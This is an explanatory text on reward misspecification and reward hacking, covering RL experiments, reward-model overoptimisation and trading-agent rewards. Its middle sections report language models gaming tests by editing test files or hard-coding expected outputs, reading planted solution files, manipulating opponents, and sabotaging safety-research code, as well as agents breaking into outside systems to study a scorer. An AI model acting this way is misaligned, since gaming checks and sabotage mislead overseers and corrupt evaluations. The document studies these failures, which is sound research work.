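Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on grids, random environments and branching trees, with about 30,000 combinations of settings and randomly drawn pairs of rewards. The true return fell after an initial rise in 19.3 per cent of cases. Larger angles made a fall more likely, and short-sighted agents suffered slightly smaller ones. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the true reward, depending on the type of environment. The 19.3 per cent isn't an estimate of how often real projects fail this way, because people don't choose their proxies at random. (The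 next section covers experiments with deliberately flawed rewards and trained agents.)

### What changes when the agent explores badly

These experiments used exact planning, without a neural network, in environments with at most a few hundred states. The algorithm was given the consequences of every action from the start. A trained agent differs in ways that affect the argument.

The most important difference is that the geometric picture has no local optima. Return is linear in the visit counts, so a small change in those counts can improve any policy except the best. In the earlier ten-step task, which pays 10 for finishing and 1 for stopping at once, an agent that always stops could finish in 1 per cent of episodes instead and raise its average return by 0.09. A real agent can't take that step, because it would have to get ten choices right together without ever having seen the result.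 Its route depends instead on what it happens to find, and the true return may fall from the outset or never fall at all.

This weakens the stopping rule's guarantee less than it weakens the explanation of why the true return rises and then falls. The rule compares only two policies at a time, so the true return can't fall as long as every update passes the test, however the algorithm chose the update. But the designer has to estimate visit counts over an enormous number of states from a limited number of episodes, which Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge may be resource-intensive and noisy. The designer also needs a reliable upper limit on ψ, perhaps from experts who score some of the agent's behaviour. If that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

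Bad exploration can also make a bad reward look good. Suppose that in the ten-step task the designer wants the agent to stop at once, and the payment of 10 is an unnoticed bug in the scoring program. As calculated earlier, an agent that starts by choosing evenly learns to stop. This local optimum would be a failure if the payment were intended, but here it keeps the agent from exploiting the bug. The agent behaves exactly as the designer wants, its score is steady, and every run with the same starting point agrees, so the reward appears to be correct.

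If someone then improves the algorithm, by starting some episodes near the end or by keeping an archive of places reached, as Go-Explore does, the agent goes straight to the bug. The designer may blame the new algorithm, even though the reward hasn't changed and the fault was already there. Skalse and colleagues mention a real case in which better optimisation changed behaviour abruptly. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues found a way of cartwheeling on the simulated runner HalfCheetah that beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

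There is a further reason to expect this when the reward is learned from data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward's training data, where the reward is least reliable. A weak optimiser stays closer to that data, so it rarely produces such outputs.

A designer who changes the algorithm, the exploration settings or the length of training should therefore check the reward again, even if it has worked for years. Keeping a weak algorithm isn't safe either, because it avoids the flaw only if the flaw is hard enough to find. If the bug had taken five steps to reach instead of ten, the original agent would have learned to exploit it.

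## What do experiments show about misspecified rewards?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether trained agents find the harmful behaviour that the theory allows. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards and trained agents of increasing ability on them. This was the first systematic study, as earlier evidence was mostly single cases, such as the boat circling in CoastRunners.

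Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks. In one, self-driving cars share a road with cars that follow a model of human driving. In another, the agent tightens or loosens social-distancing rules during an epidemic in a city based on Austin, Texas. A third agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and a fourth flies a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. For each task, they chose a true reward, trained agents on a proxy and then scored them on both.

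The proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some included the right things but gave one the wrong weight. Others measured the wrong concept, such as cars' average speed instead of commuting time. One had the wrong scope, because it measured speed only near the point where cars join the motorway.

The main experiment made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger, depending on the task. The table shows how the true reward changed as the networks grew.

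| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for health costs too small | Weight | No | No |
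| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | Concept | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Concept | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly. Agents behaved acceptably up to a certain network size, but agents with larger networks behaved quite differently and earned a much lower true reward. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Because the drop occurs between one network size and the next, a team that extrapolated from tests on small networks would get little warning.

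Only one of the four wrong weights did harm, compared with three of the four wrong concepts and the single wrong scope. This roughly fits the geometric picture in the previous section, if a moderate error in a weight turns the reward's arrow only a little. But nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, and a large enough error in a weight could do as much harm as any other flaw.

Pan and colleagues built all nine rewards to be wrong, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail either. The experiment does allow a comparison of weaker and stronger agents on the same flawed reward, which is hard to get from cases that researchers come across.

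### How stopping a car can raise the average speed

In the traffic case where the reward uses the wrong concept, cars on a slip road have to merge onto a busy motorway. The agent controls some of the cars and is rewarded for the average speed of all of them. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to keep their car stopped on the slip road.

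Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose 19 cars are on the motorway, one is waiting to join, and each has a kilometre to go. If the car merges, everyone drives at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20 and each trip takes 50 seconds. If the car stops, the other 19 can drive at 25 metres per second, and the average speed is

$$\frac{19\times 25+0}{20}=23.75$$

The reward therefore favours stopping. A stopped car lowers the average speed by a fixed amount however long it stands there, but its commute time keeps growing. Although each of the 19 drivers saves 10 seconds, the average commute is longer than if the stopped car had merged once that car's trip takes more than 240 seconds.

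As with the unnoticed bug in the previous section, the smaller networks seemed to behave as intended only because training had not found the policy that maximizes the reward as written.

### Whose true reward?

The epidemic and insulin cases are less clear. With political cost left out of the reward, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. It kept both intensive care use and the average severity of restrictions low, which many public-health officials would call a success. It lost true reward because the restrictions were strict when few people seemed to be ill, which Pan and colleagues count as a political cost.

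In the insulin task, the proxy was a medical measure of the patient's risk, and the true reward was the expected cost to a patient who can't afford the safest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed that insulin costs $0.32 per unit and an emergency visit costs $1,350, so extra insulin saves money only if it prevents at least one visit per 4,200 units or so. The larger network's treatment cost more overall, though a patient with good insurance might still prefer it.

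In two of the five harmful cases, whether the result counts as harmful depends on a choice of true reward that reasonable people could dispute. The merging case avoids this problem because hardly anyone would want a car to wait on a slip road indefinitely.

### The four cases without harm

In one of the Riverraid cases, the proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better and shot less. They survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, so the true reward rose along with the proxy. As with the glider, a wrong reward led to good behaviour, in this case because flying better raised both rewards.

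However, some of these agents found a bug that stops the plane at the start of the level while the game continues to run, and they used it to collect a high reward for surviving without shooting. The table records no harm for this proxy because it summarises the trend across network sizes, which can hide individual agents that hacked the reward.

The other Riverraid proxy, which underweighted smooth movement, also did no harm as the networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues instead varied training time, on what appears to be the same proxy, the true reward rose and then fell. If they had measured an agent's ability only by training time, they would presumably have counted this proxy as a sixth harmful case.

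They tested two other kinds of ability, each in a single task. Letting a car control its acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Giving the epidemic agent more accurate information through more random testing had the same effect, although the loss was slight. The agent did not clearly gain proxy reward in either test, so these are weaker examples of hacking than the merging car. But they do show that an agent can get worse at what its designer wants while its training score stays level.

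### Why a high correlation doesn't protect the designer

Proxies can lead to reward hacking even when they have a strong positive correlation with the true reward. Pan and colleagues ran 30 episodes with an agent from the first 1 per cent of its training and 30 with the version that had earned the highest proxy reward, then calculated the correlation between the proxy and true rewards in each set. It was usually strongly positive, though lower after training. Among the cases they tested, only the average-speed proxy was negatively correlated with its true reward.

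The reason is that all the episodes in a set come from one policy, so they differ mostly by chance. Lighter traffic in one episode, for example, improves both speed and commute time whatever the agent does. Training, however, changes the policy. Suppose an early agent has two episodes with proxy and true rewards of (10, 10) and (12, 12), and a later agent has two with (14, 4) and (16, 6). The two rewards are perfectly correlated across each agent's episodes, yet the later agent's average proxy reward is 4 higher and its average true reward is 6 lower.

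The pairs of rewards that correlated most closely showed no hacking, so a very high correlation was still a good sign. But a designer needs to know the correlation across policies, including those the agent has not yet learned, and can't measure that in advance.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect misbehaving agents without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted agent that a person had judged acceptable, and treated large differences as suspicious. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. One detector scored 89 per cent on a traffic bottleneck but 45 per cent on the epidemic. Another scored 88 per cent on the epidemic but 57 per cent on the traffic proxy with the wrong scope. An agent can also differ from the trusted one because it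 is better, so a large difference alone doesn't show that it is misbehaving.

### Labelling 15,000 episodes

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, collected 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five algorithms, and combined six automatic detectors of reward hacking. One flags a proxy reward that is unusually high relative to the true one, another flags a falling correlation between the two, and others flag strange sequences of actions or impossible scores.

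Three experts labelled 2,156 of the episodes by hand. They agreed closely with one another and found hacking in 21.3 per cent of these episodes. On the same episodes, the combined detector had a *precision* of 78.4 per cent (the share of its alarms that were correct) and a *recall* of 81.7 per cent (the share of hacked episodes that it caught). Nobody checked the other 13,091, and the researchers counted an episode as hacked when at least three of the six detectors agreed. This gave an overall rate of 23.7 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that measuring hacking with the detectors under study is circular, and they present that figure as exploratory.

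The researchers revised the paper in January 2026 and retitled it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. The 23.7 per cent figure seems to have gone from the new version, and it is best ignored. The precision and recall rest on the experts' labels, so they are more solid, but they depend on how common hacking is. If 21.3 per cent of episodes are hacked, the published figures imply that the detector wrongly flags about 6 per cent of the honest ones. If it performed equally well where only 2 per cent of episodes are hacked, its precision would be

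$$\frac{0.02\times 0.817}{0.02\times 0.817+0.98\times 0.061}\approx 0.21$$

Nearly four out of five alarms would be false.

The detector also needs the true reward, because two of its six parts compare the proxy with it. Designers can supply that reward in a simulation if they have agreed on the true objective. The detector would not work for a task like the household robot's, where nobody can measure the true objective.

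The same paper reports a controlled experiment on what makes hacking more likely. Across 600 runs in five custom environments, Shihab and colleagues varied whether the reward was dense or sparse, how closely it followed the true objective, and whether it was simple or complex. Close alignment with the true objective reduced hacking by 31.2 per cent and dense rewards by 18.7 per cent, while complex rewards raised it by 9.4 per cent.

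The finding on dense rewards is consistent with the shaping failures described earlier, in which agents circled to collect rewards for progress, because the experiment varied density and alignment separately. A designer who adds rewards for intermediate steps usually changes both, and may lose more from poorer alignment than they gain from greater density. The result supports making a good reward more frequent, but not adding just any frequent reward.

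There are also reasons to treat these effects cautiously. The paper doesn't explain who or what decided which of the 600 runs were hacked. If the detectors did, the result may partly reflect what they can detect. One of them uses correlations over 50 steps, and a sparse reward may be zero for all 50, which leaves the correlation undefined. The figure of 31.2 per cent also appears with four different meanings: the effect of alignment, one category's share of all hacking, the hacking rate in Atari games, and the amount by which hacking is more common with discrete actions than with continuous control. The last doesn't follow from the paper's own rates of 31.2 per cent for Atari and 18.4 per cent for simulated robots.

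Even the experts' 21.3 per cent is not a base rate, because three of the 15 environments were built to provoke hacking and the rate depends on the true objectives that a panel chose. For simulated robots the objective was energy efficiency, so an agent that runs fast but wastes energy might count as a hacker, although the environment's original designers only wanted speed. Measuring a base rate would require a random sample of rewards that people wrote in good faith, an independent measure of what each person wanted, and an agent trained on each reward. Knox and colleagues checked driving rewards that are closer to such a sample, but did not train agents on them.

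### Rewards learned from human judgements

When nobody can write down the true reward, developers often learn one from people's choices. They train a network, called a *reward model*, to predict which of two outputs people will prefer, then use its score as the reward. The score is a proxy, and a model trained on that score can learn to exploit its errors. Pan and colleagues cite two early examples. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues reported an agent that learned to hit the ball back and forth in Pong instead of winning the point. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues found that a language model trained too hard on a learned reward wrote summaries that people rated lower.

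Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to rate every stage of training would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true reward. They had it label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

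They fitted simple formulas to the fall. Let *d* be the square root of the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before this training. One way to optimise is to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other is reinforcement learning. The gain in true reward is then approximately

$$R_{\text{sampling}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

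where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Under the first formula, the true reward peaks at *d* = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Under the second, setting the slope α − β ln *d* − β to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain would be lost at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger reward models and more training labels made the fall less severe.

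Gao and colleagues found smooth curves, whereas Pan and colleagues found jumps. The results are compatible because Gao and colleagues measured how far a single model moves during optimisation, while Pan and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. Gao and colleagues also used a network in place of human raters, which made exact measurement possible but left open whether human ratings would follow the same curve.

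People's ratings can fall during training because of overoptimisation or because training has become unstable. Instability is the likelier explanation if the reward model's score falls at the same time, since the model being trained is then doing worse on the proxy too. Developers need both the ratings and the score to tell the two causes apart.

### Language models that train on tests

A program that checks answers avoids a reward model's mistakes, but it can have its own loopholes. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists and is rewarded for passing three tests. It can earn the full reward with a general sorting function, or with three lines that recognise the test lists and return the expected results.

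Developers and testers have found such behaviour in widely used models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases, including Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes returned the values a test expected or changed the test files, instead of writing a general solution. It also cites METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 30 per cent of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. Nobody designed these cases to produce the behaviour, so they are better evidence than a constructed proxy that the problem occurs in practice. But the 30 per cent figure applies to one model on one set of tasks.

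In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, for example by ending the test program early with a code that signals success. As it did so, it also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When asked to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of runs.

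The experiment used real tasks, but the researchers chose them for their loopholes and had told the model about the tricks. It therefore shows what can happen once a model learns to hack, but not how often ordinary production training gets that far.

### Planted loopholes

When loopholes aren't planted in advance, a person or another language model has to judge the transcripts to count hacks, and both make mistakes. Roth and colleagues avoid this by planting the loopholes themselves. They use 21 text-based games, such as Wordle and Sudoku, and give the model access to a simulated file system. Some files are harmless, but others contain a way to cheat, and a program records whether the model uses it.

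The games have four kinds of loophole. In single-player games, the model may find a file with the solution or a bug in the game's code. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, the bug lets the player put a larger disc on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. In two-player games, the model may find a file with its opponent's instructions or a file that lets it insert text into what its opponent reads.

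Roth and colleagues tested twelve models on runs of three consecutive games. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one hack for five of the models, and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Solution file | Bug in the code | Reading opponent's instructions | Editing what opponent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
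| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 5.7 |
| Average of twelve | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 |

How often a model exploits one loophole is a poor guide to how often it exploits another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the planted bugs least of the twelve models but edited its opponent's text far more often than any other. A model's overall hacking rate therefore depends mainly on which loopholes the testers planted.

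The individual figures are also rough. There were five games with bugs and five runs of each, so the difference between 28 and 36 per cent is two runs. And because a run counts as hacked if it contains a single hack, a model with an independent 10 per cent chance of hacking in each game would have a hacking rate of 27 per cent.

A low hacking rate also doesn't necessarily mean that a model avoids cheating. GPT-5.4 and the much weaker Gemma 4 31B had almost the same average hacking rate, 8.5 and 9.0 per cent. When they did not hack, GPT-5.4 won 52 per cent of its games and Gemma 40 per cent. One model may have detected the loopholes without exploiting them while the other failed to detect them, but we can't tell this from the rate alone. The link between ability and hacking that Pan and colleagues found in small agents isn't clear here, perhaps because developers also train stronger models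 not to cheat.

Roth and colleagues then varied the conditions for five of the models. For most models and games, hacking became more common as the game got harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. The medical search model similarly guessed when searching rarely worked. In both cases, the intended approach becomes less likely to succeed while the shortcut works as well as before. Forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models but didn't eliminate them. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under this kind of pressure.

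In a series of ten Wordle games with the solution file available, three models often played several games before their first hack. After that, they almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues take this as evidence that the hacks were deliberate. The pattern suggests this, but repeating the hack also takes much less effort than discovering it, because the model already knows where to find the file.

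It is also debatable whether every recorded hack is cheating. The instructions in the main comparison told the models to follow the rules of the game but didn't say which files they could open. The program counts any reading of the solution file as a hack, even if the model was only looking around. Some models mentioned the rules in their written reasoning and then dismissed the legitimate options, which is harder to explain as curiosity. However, Roth and colleagues accept that they can't always establish intent.

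The models also weren't training on these games during the experiment. Any inclination to use a loophole came from earlier training on other tasks, and the experiment can't show which rewards produced it.

### When cheating distorts the measurement itself

Hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks of the same length. It solves 40 legitimately, fails 40 and passes the other 20 by cheating. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the tester counts cheating as failure, 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, and 50 per cent if the tester leaves those 20 tasks out. The scoring rule therefore determines whether tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon, within it or exactly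 at it.

METR encountered this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It published three estimates of the model's time horizon, each scoring cheating differently, and did not consider the figures robust. The evaluation was an ordinary one with no planted loopholes, so this is evidence that cheating can be common enough to affect results in practice, but it does not establish how common cheating is with other models or tasks.

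During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. After a brief independent investigation, METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If METR is right, the agents investigated the scoring rule itself, even when this meant leaving their assigned task.

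An incident is the strongest kind of evidence that something can happen outside a laboratory. It is the weakest kind for estimating how often that happens, because people hear about the evaluation in which agents broke out but rarely about those in which similar agents had the same opportunity and left the scorer alone. The agents' motive also has to be inferred from what they wrote and did. An agent that studies the scorer to cheat may behave for a long time much like one that studies it to understand an unclear task.

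## How do rewards for trading agents fail?

Designers use several different rewards for trading agents, even though a proxy reward seems unnecessary when the owner wants money and the account balance measures it at every step. They do this because trading agents have different jobs, and because profit over a short period is weak evidence that a strategy is good.

In *portfolio choice*, the agent divides money between assets, one of which may be cash. In the simplest version, the agent decides whether to own a single asset, stay out or bet against it. *JaxMARL-HFT* (Mohl, Frey and colleagues, 2025), a simulator for high-frequency trading, defines two other common tasks. *Order execution*, the share-selling agent's task, means buying or selling a fixed quantity within a set time at the lowest possible cost. *Market making* means continually offering to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly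 higher one. The market maker earns the difference, called the *spread*, and tries not to build up a large *inventory* of shares bought but not yet sold (or sold but not yet bought back).

### What the usual rewards leave out

Let *W* be the value of the agent's cash and holdings. The two simplest rewards are profit and log return:

$$r_t^{\text{profit}}=W_{t+1}-W_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_t^{\text{log}}=\ln\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t}$$

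Without discounting, profit rewards add up to the total gain over the episode, and log-return rewards add up to the logarithm of the ratio of final to initial wealth. The two rewards treat risk differently. Suppose a bet gains 50 per cent or loses 40 per cent of the stake with equal chances. The average profit is 5 per cent of the stake, so an agent that maximises profit stakes everything. Staking everything gives an average log return of −5.3 per cent, because one win and one loss turn $100 into $90. An agent that maximises log return therefore never stakes everything on this bet.

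Both rewards ignore price impact. They value the holdings at the current market price, but an agent with a very large holding could not sell it all at that price. Designers also have to subtract trading costs. *An Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Algorithmic Trading* (2020) deducts a fixed fraction of each trade's value from the agent's cash, and warns that a strategy that is highly profitable in a simulation without trading costs can lose heavily in a real market.

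For order execution, a common measure is *slippage*, the amount lost relative to the price at the start. For a sale,

$$\text{slippage}=\sum_j Q_j\,(P_0-P_j)$$

where *Q* is the number of shares in each trade, *P* the price received and *P*₀ the starting price. An agent that sells nothing has no slippage, so Mohl and colleagues added a penalty for orders left unfilled at the end. Their agent learned to avoid the penalty almost at once. It then traded much faster than a schedule of even trades, probably because the penalty was still large enough to matter, although its costs were lower than that schedule's.

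Investors often judge a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. This describes a whole period, and an agent needs a reward at each step. John Moody and Matthew Saffell (2001) solved this with the *differential Sharpe ratio*. The agent keeps a running average *A* of its returns and a running average *B* of their squares, so the Sharpe ratio so far is *A* divided by the square root of *B* − *A*². The reward for a new return *R* is the rate at which it changes that ratio:

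$$D=\frac{B\,(R-A)-\tfrac12 A\,(R^2-B)}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}}$$

The differential Sharpe ratio, used as a reward, counts any departure from the average return as risk, including an unusually large gain. If returns have averaged 1 per cent a month with a standard deviation of 2 per cent, a monthly gain above about 9.5 per cent produces a negative reward.

Market makers often train on profit less an inventory penalty, such as

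$$r_t=W_{t+1}-W_t-\rho I_t^2$$

where *I* is the inventory and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square, holding 1,000 shares costs a hundred times as much as holding 100. The designer has to guess ρ, and the penalty is the same in a calm market as in a crash. A recent reward for portfolio choice, in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), addresses this by dividing the return after costs by recent volatility and subtracting a penalty for exposure during a crash. Recent volatility is only an estimate of future risk, though, and it may be very low just before a shock.

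### A loss missing from the training history

Suppose a strategy gains 1 per cent in 98 per cent of months and loses 60 per cent in the rest. Its average monthly return is

$$0.98\times 1-0.02\times 60=-0.22 \text{ per cent}$$

so the owner would do better to hold cash. But the chance that 24 months in a row contain no loss is 0.98 to the power 24, or about 62 per cent. In such a two-year history the strategy turns $100 into $127 without a single bad month. An agent that trains on it learns, correctly for that history, that the strategy beats cash.

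Fixing this requires more history. The data would have to cover more than twelve years to have a 95 per cent chance of including even one loss, assuming the market stays the same for that long. Longer training only replays the same 24 months, and better exploration wouldn't help because the agent has already tried the strategy in all of them.

Replacing profit with another common reward doesn't help either. Log return penalises the large loss more heavily, and by that measure the strategy averages −0.86 per cent a month over the long run. But in the history without a loss, its log return is positive every month. The Sharpe ratio is even worse, because the returns in that history never vary, so their standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite.

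An agent that can choose among many strategies is more exposed to the problem. If ten independent strategies all have these odds, the chance that at least one shows no loss over two years is above 99.9 per cent. The agent will pick a strategy that shows no loss because it looks best, which is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law.

The profit reward in this example is sound because it ranks the strategy below cash in the real market. The fault is in the training data, which act as an inaccurate simulator. However, designers can make the reward itself misspecified by clipping it, a common way to keep training stable. Clipping replaces any reward beyond a limit with the limit. If no month can score below −40 per cent, the strategy's average becomes 0.98 − 0.80 = +0.18 per cent, and the agent would choose it over cash even with unlimited data.

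An option seller collects a fee for taking on someone else's risk, usually keeps most of it, and occasionally has to pay out far more. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) studies when to close such positions on the S&P 500. It describes training from random weights as often unstable in markets, where rewards are noisy and dominated by rare bad events. It therefore starts from a policy trained on labelled examples. This may make training more stable, but the labels also come from past prices, so they can't include losses that never happened.

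### Market makers that speculate

Suppose a market maker offers to buy 100 shares at $99.50 and to sell 100 at $101.00. If both trades go through, it earns $150. If only the purchase goes through, it owns 100 shares, and its profit depends on where the price goes next.

Spooner, Fearnley and colleagues (2018), in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two sources of profit:

$$\Psi=\psi_{\text{sell}}+\psi_{\text{buy}}+I\,\Delta m$$

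The first two terms are what the agent earns on its sales and purchases relative to the *mid-price*, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell. The last is its inventory times the change in the mid-price. They rebuilt the order books of ten stocks from records covering January to August 2010 and trained agents to trade in them. (The agents estimated returns with a simpler method than a deep network.)

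Agents that trained on plain profit regularly held large, one-sided inventories, which amounts to betting on the price. Spooner and colleagues suggest that the inventory term was so large and variable that it swamped the earnings from the spread. Their remedy was to reduce the reward for gains on inventory and leave the losses alone:

$$r=\Psi-\max(0,\;\eta\, I\,\Delta m)$$

A calculation shows why this works. Suppose the agent holds 1,000 shares and the price is equally likely to rise or fall by one cent. Under plain profit it gains or loses $10, an average of zero, so holding the shares doesn't lower its average score. With η = 0.6 its reward is 4 or −10, an average of −3. The agent can still follow a strong trend, because holding the shares has a positive average reward if the chance of a rise is above 1/(2 − η), or 71 per cent. Reducing gains and losses equally would bring the average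 back to zero and remove the reason to sell. Spooner and colleagues found that this symmetric version made the agents' flaws worse.

On later data not used in training, the asymmetric reward cut the variation in daily profit for all ten stocks, while average profit rose for five and fell for five. Measured in units of 10,000 market spreads, the average for the bank HSBC rose from −12.5 to 13.9 and its standard deviation fell from 155 to 11. For the Spanish bank Santander, the average fell from 39.6 to 5.8 and the standard deviation from 256 to 13. An owner who wanted a steady market maker would therefore have reason to prefer the asymmetric reward, but one who cared only about average profit would have no clear reason to.

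The reward also affected learning. On HSBC, the variation in reward grew during training under plain profit but shrank when η was 0.1 or higher. At about the same value, the agents switched from large inventories to small, balanced ones. So plain profit didn't discourage speculation here, and its noise made any policy harder to learn.

Speculation can be a sensible way for an agent to make a profit. Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market*, trained a market maker in a simulation where prices drifted up or down. It learned to hold shares when the drift was upward and short them when it was downward. The agent's owner may not want that risk, but a reward based only on profit doesn't account for it.

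*Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also finds that rewards based only on profit can produce ineffective and unstable agents, and the baseline in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) still uses Spooner's asymmetric reward. An important limit of the 2018 results is that the simulator replayed old orders, so the agent's trades could not move the price. Spooner and colleagues kept those trades small for this reason, and they left fees for later work.

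### Eleven reward components, one at a time

A designer can add a separate penalty for each risk. *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) uses an eleven-part reward for an agent that trades euros against dollars. Profit after costs has a weight of 1. The other parts are a small bonus for holding a profitable position and penalties for volatility, *drawdown* (the fall from the highest account value so far), trading costs, frequent trading, adding to winning positions, adding to losing ones, heavy borrowing, forced liquidation and forbidden actions.

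Saidd trained seven versions, from profit alone (r1) to all eleven parts (r7), on hourly prices from 2022 to the start of 2025.

| Version | Total return (%) | Largest drawdown (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (profit only) | 27.8 | 10.5 | 0.41 |
| r2 | 12.2 | 8.6 | 0.24 |
| r3 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 0.64 |
| r4 | 43.2 | 5.7 | 0.69 |
| r5 | 41.7 | 4.1 | 0.59 |
| r6 | 24.6 | 7.7 | 0.41 |
| r7 (all eleven) | 57.1 | 2.3 | 0.77 |

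The full reward did best on every measure, but return fell by more than half from r1 to r2 and dropped again at r6. Saidd concludes that the components interact, so a designer can't predict a penalty's effect from its purpose.

That is plausible, but the table can't establish it. Each version was trained only once, and earlier experiments with simulated robots showed that runs can differ widely when only the seed changes. Saidd also measured every result on the same prices the agent trained on, so a return of 57 per cent may partly reflect memorised prices. Saidd makes no claim about performance on new data.

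Saidd acknowledges that none of the components added to the reward has the potential-based form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Trading costs count twice, once within profit and again as a penalty, so the reward discourages trading more strongly than profit alone would. The holding bonus rewards the agent for being in a promising state, the kind of reward that Marklund and colleagues warn about, and it could delay a sale the agent should make. The penalty for forced liquidation has a weight of 2, but the total reward at each step can't go below −1. If a liquidation scores −1 before weighting, clipping removes at least half of the penalty.

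In Saidd's comparison of two sets of actions, which agent is better depends on the choice of true reward. The agent with ten possible actions had the higher return, at 57.1 per cent against 33.2 per cent, but the agent with only three had the higher Sharpe ratio, at 2.43 against 0.77.

### How trading costs can teach an agent not to trade

Exploration is expensive in a market. In Saidd's simulation, a policy that traded at random lost 34.6 per cent, while one that bought at the start and held lost 1.1 per cent. An untrained agent trades more or less at random, so the first thing it can learn is to trade less.

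Suppose an agent trades at each step with probability *x*. When it trades, it follows a useful signal with probability *q* and goes against it otherwise. Following the signal gains 2 on average, going against it loses 2, and every trade costs 1. The average reward per step is

$$J(x,q)=x\,[\,2(2q-1)-1\,]=x\,(4q-3)$$

The best policy is to trade at every step and always follow the signal, which earns 1. The slopes are

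$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x}=4q-3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=4x$$

An agent that hasn't learned the signal starts at *q* = 0.5, where the slope for *x* is −1, so it begins to trade less. It also learns to follow the signal, but more slowly the less it trades. Trading becomes worthwhile once *q* passes 0.75. If training moves *x* and *q* in proportion to their slopes, an agent that starts by trading half the time reaches that point and eventually trades at every step. One that starts by trading a fifth of the time stops trading when *q* has reached only 0.6. No small change from there raises the reward, so not trading is a local optimum.

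The agent gets stuck if it starts with *x* below *c*/2*m*, where *m* is the gain from following the signal and *c* is the cost per trade. Higher costs therefore widen the range of starting values that leave it stuck.

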